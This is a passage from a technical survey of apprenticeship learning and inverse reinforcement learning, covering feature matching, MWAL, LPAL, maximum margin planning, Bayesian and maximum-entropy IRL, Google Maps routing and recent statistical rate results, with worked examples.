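As long as $t$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, this factor stays below a fixed number less than 1, and repeating it gives the theorem. The max-margin method considers all mixtures of the policies found so far, so its distance shrinks by at least as much. (Zahavy and colleagues get rid of the logarithm by using the standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe.)

The second theorem concerns the demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's total reward if the number of demonstrations is at least

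$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Its proof divides the error into two halves. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded samples is likely to be from its expected value, shows that $m$ demonstrations are enough to estimate each of the $k$ features to within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$. The Euclidean error in $\Phi_E$ is then at most $\varepsilon/2$. The algorithm runs until it is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the estimate, so by the triangle inequality the total error is at most $\varepsilon$.

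The bound does not depend on the number of states. A learner that copies actions from a table needs expert data for each state that matters, whereas this one needs only $k$ averages. The planner uses the transition function or a simulator to work out what to do in states where the expert was not observed.

Even so, the bound is large. For $k=10$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it calls for about 12,000 trajectories to come within 1 of the expert, when total rewards can reach 10. The proof of the first theorem gives an upper bound of about 6,900 planning runs to bring the distance down to 1. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments used only 30 rounds and a single two-minute demonstration of each style.

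The theorem cannot explain that success. For one trajectory and the 15 features of the driving task, it gives a bound of about 14 on the gap, although the largest possible gap is 1. The bound is this loose partly because Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for features that vary as much as their range allows. The theorem also counts a trajectory as a single sample regardless of its length, although two minutes of driving past one car after another already include a good deal of averaging.

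### Gridworlds and driving styles

The first experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with the same noisy moves as Ng and Russell's smaller grid. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square regions, each with its own feature, and gave about a tenth of the regions a random positive reward. The expert was optimal and $\gamma$ was 0.99. When the learner had the expert's exact feature expectations, both algorithms converged at similar speeds over 30 rounds, with the projection method slightly ahead.

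Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations from one to 100,000 and compared feature matching with three ways of copying the expert's actions. The first repeated whatever the expert had done in a state and acted at random in states the expert had not visited. The other two used a single rule for each region, either sampling actions at the expert's frequencies or always taking the most common one. Feature matching approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while the first copying method needed far more. The two regional rules never reached the expert's performance, because a good policy has to take different actions in different states of the same region.

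The comparison favoured feature matching in two ways. Its planner had the exact transition function, which none of the copying methods used. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy on its list, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. Without it, a user would have to choose a policy by inspection or accept the mixture.

The second set of experiments used a simulated highway. The learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and can steer into any of three lanes or onto the verge on either side. The features were which of these five positions the car was in and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes (1,200 time steps) each. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right, and the "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. Two more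 styles stay on the right, one leaving the road to avoid cars and the other returning to the road to hit them. The last keeps to the middle lane and ignores traffic.

The table gives the share of time spent in collision, along with the collision weight in the reward that produced the selected policy.

| Style | Expert | Learner | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
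| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner had captured the style in every case. The weights also make sense, though no theorem guarantees this. They treat collisions as bad for the nice drivers, good for the nasty ones and nearly irrelevant for the driver who ignores traffic. Other behaviour matched less closely, and the nasty expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane while the learner spent 32%. The performance gap between expert and learner is unknown because nobody had written down a true reward for any of these styles. A person chose each policy by looking at how it drove.

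These methods all depend on the designer's list of features. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, observe that this list can be hard to draw up. They let the user supply a rough guess of the whole cost function and penalise departures from it. Without the penalty, their problem reduces to ordinary apprenticeship learning.

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns the features during training. Like the projection method, it uses the difference between the expert's feature expectations and the learner's as the reward, but it improves one policy in small steps and never solves a full planning problem. From a single demonstration without action labels, it scored 16% higher on average than competing methods across ten simulated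 control tasks. The learned features are not guaranteed to be able to represent the expert's reward, and the evidence that they do is the method's performance on these tasks.

### Doing better than the expert

Feature matching keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, so the learner can do neither much worse nor much better, which is a drawback if the expert drives badly. Syed and Schapire noted in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that a designer who can list the features often knows which of them are good and which are bad. For example, the designer may know that collisions are bad without knowing their exact weight. If the designer defines every feature so that more of it is better, the unknown weights are all non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1.

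Under this assumption the learner can look for the mixture $\psi$ that achieves

$$v^*=\max_\psi\min_w\;\big[w\cdot\Phi(\psi)-w\cdot\Phi_E\big].$$

This is a zero-sum game. The learner picks a mixture of policies, and an opponent picks the weights that make the mixture perform worst relative to the expert. In the three-policy driving task, suppose both lanes are known to be good. The expert spends a tenth of the time off the road. A learner that divides that tenth equally between the lanes has feature expectations $(0.65,0.35)$ and beats the expert by 0.05 on each feature, and so by 0.05 under any weights the opponent can choose. No other mixture has a better worst case, so $v^*=0.05$.

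The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner then faces an ordinary planning problem, and the best policy for those weights scores at least as well as the expert.

Written out as a table, the game would need a column for every deterministic policy, which is hopeless. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), plays it without the table:

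1. Give each feature the weight $1/k$.
2. Run the planning subroutine to find the best policy for the current weights.
3. Compute that policy's feature expectations. Multiply the weight of feature $i$ by $\beta^{g_i}$, where $g_i=\big((1-\gamma)(\Phi_i(\pi)-\Phi_{E,i})+2\big)/4$ and $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. After $T$ rounds, return the mixture that picks each round's policy with probability $1/T$.

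Since $\beta$ is below 1, a feature loses weight when the policy exceeds the expert on it and gains weight when the policy falls short. In the driving task with $T=100$, $\beta$ is about 0.895. With equal weights the two lanes tie. If the planner returns the right-lane policy, it exceeds the expert by 0.4 on the first feature and falls short by 0.3 on the second. The weights move to 0.495 and 0.505, so the planner returns the middle-lane policy next. Each middle-lane round shifts the weights back nearly twice as far, so over many rounds the planner returns the right-lane policy about 65% of the time, which matches its share in the best mixture.

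Zahavy and colleagues give a short form of the proof, which has two parts. First, the planner's policy in each round is the best possible reply to that round's weights, so under those weights it beats the expert by at least $v^*$. Second, the multiplicative rule has no regret, meaning that its changing weights keep the learner's average score almost as low as the best fixed weights in hindsight would have. The true weights are one such fixed choice, so under them the mixture beats the expert by at least $v^*$ minus an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{\log k}/((1-\gamma)\sqrt{T})$.

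To come within $\varepsilon$ of this target with probability $1-\delta$, Syed and Schapire require

$$T\ge\frac{9\ln k}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2},\qquad m\ge\frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is a third of $\varepsilon$ if the planner, the simulation and the features are exact, and less otherwise. The number of features now enters only through a logarithm. For the ten-feature example above this makes little difference, and the bound on planning runs is even somewhat higher, at about 9,300. For 1,000 features it is about 28,000, against 1.15 million for Abbeel and Ng, and the number of demonstrations falls from about 2.1 million to 19,000. The saving in demonstrations comes from a closer analysis, since weights that add up to 1 cannot turn small errors in many features into an error larger than the biggest of them. Syed and Schapire believe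 that the projection method would benefit from the same argument.

Syed and Schapire tested the projection method and MWAL on a highway simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. The projection method had the same collision rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method reproduced this behaviour exactly, while MWAL drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. MWAL behaved the same way with no expert, which amounts to setting $\Phi_E$ to zero and finding the policy with the best worst-case performance.

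The last two results show how much of the improvement comes from the designer. MWAL drove the same way after watching a terrible driver as after watching nobody, because the signs of the features already ruled out that driver's behaviour. It could not have learned Abbeel and Ng's nasty style from these features, even if the user had wanted it. If the sign of a feature is uncertain, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. When every feature is paired with its negative, $v^*$ is zero and the learner goes back to matching the expert.

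Syed and Schapire also consider a learner without the transition function. It estimates the transitions from the demonstrations and assumes that any state-action pair the expert rarely visited leads to a dead end. The bound on the number of demonstrations then grows with $|S|^3|A|$. For the 128-by-128 grid, this factor alone is about $1.8\times10^{13}$. The earlier theorems require few demonstrations only because the learner gets the dynamics from another source.

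### A single linear program

MWAL still calls the planner in every round and returns a mixture of many policies. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) avoided both problems by working with the occupancy measure. Abbeel and Ng had suggested in 2004 that working with this measure might lead to another algorithm.

The opponent's best reply to any policy is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst with the expert. The game therefore amounts to making the smallest of $k$ differences as large as possible. The algorithm, LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning), solves

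$$\max_{B,\,d}\;B\quad\text{subject to}\quad B\le\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a)-\Phi_{E,i}\quad\text{for each feature } i,$$

where $d$ must also be non-negative and obey the same conservation law for visits as in ordinary planning by linear program. The features may now depend on the action as well as the state. The solver returns an occupancy measure, and dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives an ordinary policy that makes no random draw at the start. There is no loop and no planner. The constraints on $d$ describe every policy at once, and the program chooses among them directly.

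The learner can convert any mixture of policies into a single policy with the same expected reward by averaging the occupancy measures of the mixture's components and then applying the same division. This works for the output of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms too.

Syed and colleagues measured how long each algorithm took to reach 95% of an optimal expert's value on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. On a 256-by-256 grid, LPAL took just under 10 minutes and the fastest version of MWAL took about 24 minutes. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, LPAL took 11 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL took 19 minutes.

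MWAL and LPAL differed in performance as well as speed. On the highway simulator, Syed and colleagues used three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learners under 10,000 random sets of weights. After watching the fast driver, MWAL averaged 9.83 and LPAL 8.84, compared with 8.25 for the expert. The other two experts gave similar results. The two algorithms have the same guarantee, so the guarantee does not capture a difference that matters in practice.

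Syed and colleagues attribute the difference to ties between policies. No policy can beat the fast expert on speed, so a policy's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature can't be above zero. Any policy that drives at full speed and is no worse than the expert on the other two features therefore solves the linear program, which doesn't favour policies with fewer collisions. MWAL keeps some weight on every feature while it runs, and its planner makes any improvements it can. Syed and colleagues recommend MWAL for users who suspect that their expert is far from optimal.

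Like any linear program over occupancy measures, LPAL becomes unwieldy in large environments. The largest grid takes about 262,000 variables, and a robot with a camera would need far too many. Ho and colleagues later kept the worst-case objective but replaced the linear program with policy gradients.

### Maximum margin planning

Feature matching and its successors produce a policy for one environment, but a mobile robot crosses new ground on every trip. It already has a fast route planner but lacks a way to convert sensor readings, such as slope or vegetation, into a cost for each patch of ground. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) learns that conversion from paths that a person has drawn on several maps.

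The learner looks for feature weights under which each drawn path costs less than every alternative, by a margin that depends on how bad the alternative is. In the simplest version, the badness (or loss) of a path is the number of cells it visits that the teacher's path does not. A path that strays into one extra cell may cost almost as little as the teacher's, while a completely different route has to look much worse. Each round has three steps:

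1. Subtract the loss from the current cost map, so that cells the teacher avoided look cheaper than they are, and run the planning subroutine on the result for every map.
2. Compare the feature totals of the planner's path with those of the teacher's path.
3. Raise the cost of features that the planner's path has more of, lower the cost of those that the teacher's path has more of, and shrink all the weights slightly.

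Suppose the teacher follows 10 cells of road when a shortcut crosses 6 cells of grass, and both surfaces start at a cost of 1 per cell. The shortcut costs 6, or 0 after subtracting its loss of 6, so the planner takes it. Ignoring the shrinkage, a step size of 0.04 lowers the cost of road to 0.6 per cell and raises that of grass to 1.24. The road route now costs 6 and the shortcut 7.44, so the planner would follow the teacher if the loss were not subtracted. Subtracting it reduces the shortcut's cost to 1.44, so the planner still takes the shortcut. A second step changes the costs per cell to 0.2 and 1.48. The road route then costs 2 and the shortcut 2.88 after the subtraction, so the learner stops changing the weights.

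The planner still runs in every round, but it can be any planner. Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a standard shortest-path search algorithm, which can handle maps too large for a general quadratic programming solver. They also prove a guarantee for a learner that receives $n$ maps one at a time and is shown the correct path after each attempt. If some weights $w^*$ satisfy all the margins, and the features have length at most 1, the total loss is at most $\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$, so the average loss per map tends to zero as $n$ grows.

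That guarantee is about how closely the learner's paths resemble the expert's, whereas Abbeel and Ng's is about performance under an unseen reward. Ratliff and colleagues consider feature matching the more demanding of the two, since a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does about as well as the expert under every linear reward. Their own method doesn't assume that the expert is maximising anything, but it also doesn't bound how much worse the learner might do on a cost the expert does care about. It still uses the margin to choose one cost function from the many that fit. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) uses entropy instead.

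In the first experiment, the learner was shown one path drawn on a satellite image and then planned paths in a different part of the image. Its paths kept to roads when the example followed a road, and favoured tree cover when the example stayed hidden among trees. The second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter. The learner's paths over new ground often matched the teacher's closely, and where they differed, they still avoided buildings and grass.

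Ratliff and colleagues compared this with a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move from local features. The classifier was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor. Hand-labelling areas as low, medium or high cost gave the learner far more information, but the resulting paths were still clearly worse than those learned from demonstrations. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues soon extended the method to add new features as it learned, and also applied it to legged robots, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2006).

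These experiments tested Ng and Russell's claim about transfer, and the costs carried over to new ground. But that ground had the same kinds of terrain as before, and the robot could move in the same ways.

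## Choosing among the rewards that fit, from 2007

Suppose a driver has a 10-minute route and an 11-minute route to work, and takes the shorter one on 90% of trips. The only cost per minute that makes both choices optimal is zero, so under a method that assumes an optimal expert, the driver appears not to care about time. Feature matching can reproduce the driver's average travel time, but in larger problems many mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among them. From 2007, researchers dealt with both problems by modelling an expert who usually, but not always, takes the better action.

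### A probability for every reward

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for a single reward with a probability distribution over all of them. They assume that an expert with reward $R$ chooses actions with probability

$$\Pr(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert. At $\alpha=0$ the expert acts at random, and a very large $\alpha$ makes the expert nearly optimal.

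If each minute of travel has weight $w$, the odds in favour of the shorter route are $e^{\alpha w}$. Setting them to 9 gives $\alpha w=\ln 9\approx 2.2$. The recorded trips determine only this product, so we can't tell from them whether the driver is careless and hates delay or is careful and minds it slightly. With $\alpha=1$, the weight is 2.2 per minute, and the model predicts that the driver will take a route two minutes longer on about 1 trip in 82.

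By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward given the demonstrations is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of every recorded action. Users can put what they know in advance into the prior. A Laplace prior favours rewards that are close to zero in most states. If the expert is optimal and its whole policy is known, the most probable reward under this prior is the one that Ng and Russell's linear program returns.

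A learner that only needs a policy can plan with the average reward. A fixed policy's expected total reward is linear in $R$, so averaging it over all plausible rewards gives the policy's value under the average reward. The policy that is optimal for the average reward therefore has the smallest expected loss.

Computing that average exactly is too hard, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with a sampler called PolicyWalk:

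1. Start from a random reward and run the planning subroutine to find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward on a fine grid.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the proposal. If it isn't, run the planner again, starting from the current policy.
4. Move to the proposal if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

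The rewards visited in a long run approximate the distribution. Each proposed reward requires new action values, but the optimal policy seldom changes much between neighbouring rewards, so a few planning steps are usually enough.

For a uniform prior and $N$ states, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of steps needed grows only as $N^2$. The proof requires rewards no larger than about $1/N$. They consider this harmless because the user can scale the rewards up afterwards, but with $\alpha$ fixed, smaller rewards make the modelled expert more random. The guarantee therefore covers only experts whose choices get noisier as the number of states grows.

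On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered both rewards and policies better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The experts were imperfect, which suits a model that allows for mistakes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later made each step take much less computation by sampling action values and computing the reward from them, which avoids planning. Its sampler scales better than PolicyWalk and works in continuous spaces.

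### Maximum entropy

Ramachandran and Amir's formula compares actions one state at a time, so it can give equally good paths different probabilities. In an example from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A driver at A has two equally good actions, so the separate path gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. The percentages can differ on the return trip because the paths branch at different places.

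The alternative is to assign probabilities to whole paths. Let $f_\zeta$ be the feature totals of path $\zeta$ and $\tilde f$ their average over the demonstrations. Among all distributions whose average features equal $\tilde f$, the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$. This is the most even distribution that the data allow, and so adds no preference that the features don't imply. With a multiplier $\theta$ for the feature constraint and $\eta$ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ must be zero:

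$$-\log P(\zeta)-1+\theta\cdot f_\zeta+\eta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$ over all paths. The multipliers $\theta$ act as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, so each of the three paths from A to B gets a third. Counting paths has a drawback of its own, since two paths that differ by a single side street still count twice.

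To find $\theta$, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, $\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$. Its gradient is

$$\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\,f_\zeta,$$

the expert's average features minus the model's. The function has no local peaks to get stuck on, and at its maximum the two averages match. The learner therefore inherits Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for every reward that is linear in the features.

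The driver's trips average 10.1 minutes. When the weight, or cost per minute, is zero, the model takes each route half the time and averages 10.5 minutes, so following the gradient raises the weight. At a weight of 1 the model averages 10.27 minutes, and at $\ln 9$ it averages exactly 10.1. If the driver had taken the shorter route every time, no finite weight would match the driver's average, and the estimate would grow until the user stopped it or penalised large weights.

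### Why chance needs a causal model

The argument so far assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the 2008 method multiplies $e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$ by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. This approximation assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour.

Suppose one of the driver's routes is now a side road that always takes 11 minutes, and the other is a motorway that takes 10 minutes or, if there is an accident, 14. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the driver learns which it is only after turning onto the motorway. The side road is a minute shorter on average, so a driver with weight $\ln 9$ should take it on 90% of trips. Under the 2008 formula, the odds in favour of the motorway are

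$$\tfrac12\big(9^{11-10}+9^{11-14}\big)\approx 4.5,$$

and the model predicts that the driver takes the motorway 82% of the time. It gives the fast motorway trip a high probability because of its reward, as though the driver could partly choose whether there will be an accident. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a risk-seeking bias. Osa and colleagues describe it as a bonus for the environment's own randomness, which can attract a policy to unpredictable states.

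Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the randomness in the actions, given what the agent knows when it acts. Causal entropy is the expected sum of $-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ along a trajectory. Maximising it while matching the expert's features gives a policy that the learner can compute backwards from the last step:

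$$Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

This is soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum over actions in ordinary value iteration with a smooth version. The model now takes a plain average over chance outcomes, so it again gives the side road a 90% probability. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) confirms that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when the dynamics are deterministic.

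In the ten-step road-and-ditch task, a soft-optimal policy is more likely to steer when a mistake would lead to more steps in the ditch. With a reward of −1 for each step in the ditch, the policy steers with probability 98.6% at the first step, when a mistake would put it in the ditch for nine steps. The probability falls to 73% at the ninth step and 50% at the tenth, where drifting has no consequences.

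Each gradient step runs this planner once, which takes about as much computation as ordinary planning. A forward pass from the start then computes the policy's occupancy measure, which gives the model's feature averages.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal and non-causal models on a three-agent pursuit game in a small grid, where moves sometimes fail. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. They also tested learning from five noisy demonstrations of a simulated helicopter hovering. Maximum margin planning produced a poor controller because no cost made the demonstrations optimal. The best controller for the cost learned with causal entropy performed at least as well as the demonstrations, and Ziebart and colleagues show that this always holds when the true cost is quadratic.

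### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested the 2008 method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn on a path. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, the researchers trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on 7,403 trips. Given the start and destination, each model predicted the route.

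| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | |
| Action-by-action model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The action-by-action model uses Ramachandran and Amir's formula for choices. Most of the improvement over the fastest route comes from learning costs at all, since the two probabilistic models differ by only about one percentage point in distance. They differ more in log-probability. On a typical trip, maximum entropy gives the real route nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action model does, which matters for uses such as guessing a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

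### Routes for Google Maps

Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied these methods to a worldwide network of 200 million road segments, with 110 million recorded trips for training and 10 million for validation. Soft value iteration takes a lot of computation at this scale because information about the destination has to spread outwards one segment at a time. It can also fail altogether, because the paths it sums over include those that circle a block any number of times, and the sum becomes infinite if the cost function assigns too low a cost to driving.

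The Google researchers' algorithm, RHIP (receding horizon inverse planning), uses the soft policy for the first $H$ steps and then assumes that the driver follows the best remaining route, which a standard shortest-path search finds with little computation. With $H=0$ this amounts to maximum margin planning, with $H=1$ to the choice model of Bayesian IRL, and with unlimited $H$ to maximum entropy. Setting $H=10$ gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may weigh all nearby options and only approximate those farther away.

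They first compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, counting a route as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly. The fastest route was correct on 40.3% of car trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns raised this to 42.7%. The table shows results for the learned models, first with a linear reward and then with a 360-million-parameter reward that combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment.

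| Method | Linear reward | Large reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL (most probable reward only) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The larger reward model improved each of the three probabilistic methods by nearly five points, while the methods differed from one another by less than half a point. The researchers call RHIP's lead statistically significant, but they use a threshold of $p<0.122$, looser than the usual 0.05. Some of the larger model's advantage came from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, it learned to ignore a gate that had caused the map to list an open road as private.

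The worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It raised accuracy for cars from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested only in the smaller areas, the gain was about 24%.

Google's reward works for any destination, whereas a table of actions would need separate entries for each one. However, the researchers trained a separate reward model for each region, and these models were less accurate when tested in other regions. Local preferences are one explanation. Another is that the reward includes an adjustment for every road segment, and a model has no learned adjustments for roads outside its training data.

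### The same model in economics

Economists had already derived the same equations from different assumptions. In dynamic discrete choice models, such as the one in John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus depot replaces its engines, the decision-maker optimises perfectly, but each action's reward includes a random term that only the decision-maker sees. If these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random quantities, the observed choices follow the soft-optimal policy exactly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the two models as nearly isomorphic.

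The driver's weight is $\ln 9$ in both models, but they explain the longer trips differently. Bayesian IRL treats them as mistakes, so a learner with the same reward should always take the shorter route. In the economic model, the driver had a good reason for the longer route on those days, perhaps an errand, so a learner that never takes it may be doing worse.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this connection to remove the planner from the loop. It starts from the fact that $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the expert's own choice probabilities, is already a reward for which the expert is soft-optimal. Many others fit too, so the user settles the matter with a convention, for instance that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. More generally, the user picks a reference policy $\mu$ and fixes its average reward in each state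 at $g(s)$. The method then has two steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, $\hat u(s,a)$.
2. Solve $Q(s,a)=\hat u(s,a)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$ by repeated regression on the recorded transitions, with $a'$ drawn from $\mu$. The reward is $Q(s,a)$ minus its average under $\mu$, plus $g(s)$.

For the driver, the classifier gives $\ln 0.9$ for the shorter route and $\ln 0.1$ for the longer one. If the shorter route's reward is set to zero, the longer route's reward is $\ln 0.1-\ln 0.9\approx-2.2$. Step 2 evaluates a fixed policy instead of searching for the best one, so it needs neither a simulator nor a planner.

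In simulations with 200 trajectories and a rarely used reference action, the new method's mean squared error in the reward was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier two-step method. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70, respectively. The new method needs varied data. Its error bound grows as the expert's least likely action becomes rarer, and it has little information to use when the expert's actions almost never vary.

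Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a similar two-step method that selects a reward by least squares. They stress that different rewards can still lead to the same policy, even though entropy regularization gives each reward a unique optimal policy.

### How fast the estimates improve

Two ways of fitting a soft-optimal expert now look interchangeable. Maximum likelihood picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Min-max IRL picks the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable reward plus entropy. It minimises

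$$J^*(r)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t r(s^i_t,a^i_t),\qquad J^*(r)=\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\beta$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. With linear rewards this is maximum causal entropy IRL, and adversarial imitation later used the same objective. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the two approaches as equivalent.

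Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show when this is true. For any single trajectory and reward,

$$J^*(r)-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)=-\beta\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the soft-optimal policy for $r$, and the bracketed terms include one for the draw of the starting state. The right-hand side is the maximum-likelihood loss, and the first two terms on the left are the min-max loss. The bracketed terms measure luck, meaning how much better or worse the next state was than expected. If the dynamics and starting state are deterministic, they are all zero and the methods agree on any data. If not, they average out over infinitely many demonstrations but not over a finite set.

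The motorway example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the learner records ten trips, nine on the side road and one on the motorway. Maximum likelihood fits the choices, giving a weight of $\ln 9$. Min-max IRL matches the average time. If there was an accident on the motorway trip, the average is 11.3 minutes, which a soft-optimal driver would reach by taking the motorway 30% of the time, so the weight falls to 0.85. If there was no accident, the average is 10.9 minutes. No policy has an expected time that low, so the weight grows without limit.

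Maximum likelihood uses data more efficiently here, but it is generally harder to compute. The min-max loss is convex in the reward, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum. The likelihood loses this convexity because its luck terms subtract one convex function from another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and efficient to compute under random dynamics.

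Their main theorem covers min-max IRL with a reward linear in $d$ features. With $n$ demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks as $1/n$, as does the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the learned policy predicts the expert's trajectories than the best policy available to the method. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$, so a tenfold improvement required a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on a squared error of order $\beta d/n$, even when given the approximate location of the true weights. The two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class. The upper bound also holds for other experts, but then it compares the learner with the best policy in the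 class.

The theorem measures errors in the weights by how strongly they affect behaviour. For the driver with two fixed routes and $\beta=1$, this sensitivity is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, so 100 trips give a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/(100\times0.09)}=0.33$ on a weight of 2.2.

The theorem assumes that the demonstrations are independent, that the learner knows the dynamics and can minimise the loss exactly, and that every change in the weights changes behaviour. It also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, and this number grows as the expert becomes more predictable. If the driver chose the shorter route 99.9% of the time, there would be about a 90% chance that 100 recorded trips contained no exceptions, in which case the estimated weight would be infinite.

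## Compounding errors and expert corrections, 2010 to 2019

Behaviour cloning needs no planner or simulator, unlike most inverse reinforcement learning, but a cloned policy can predict the expert's actions well and still perform badly. For instance, the classifier that Ratliff and colleagues tested in 2006 usually predicted a teacher's next move correctly but produced poor paths. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) attributed such failures to the way a learner's actions affect its future inputs. One wrong action can lead to a state that no demonstration contains, where further mistakes are more likely.

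### A gap that grows with the square of the horizon

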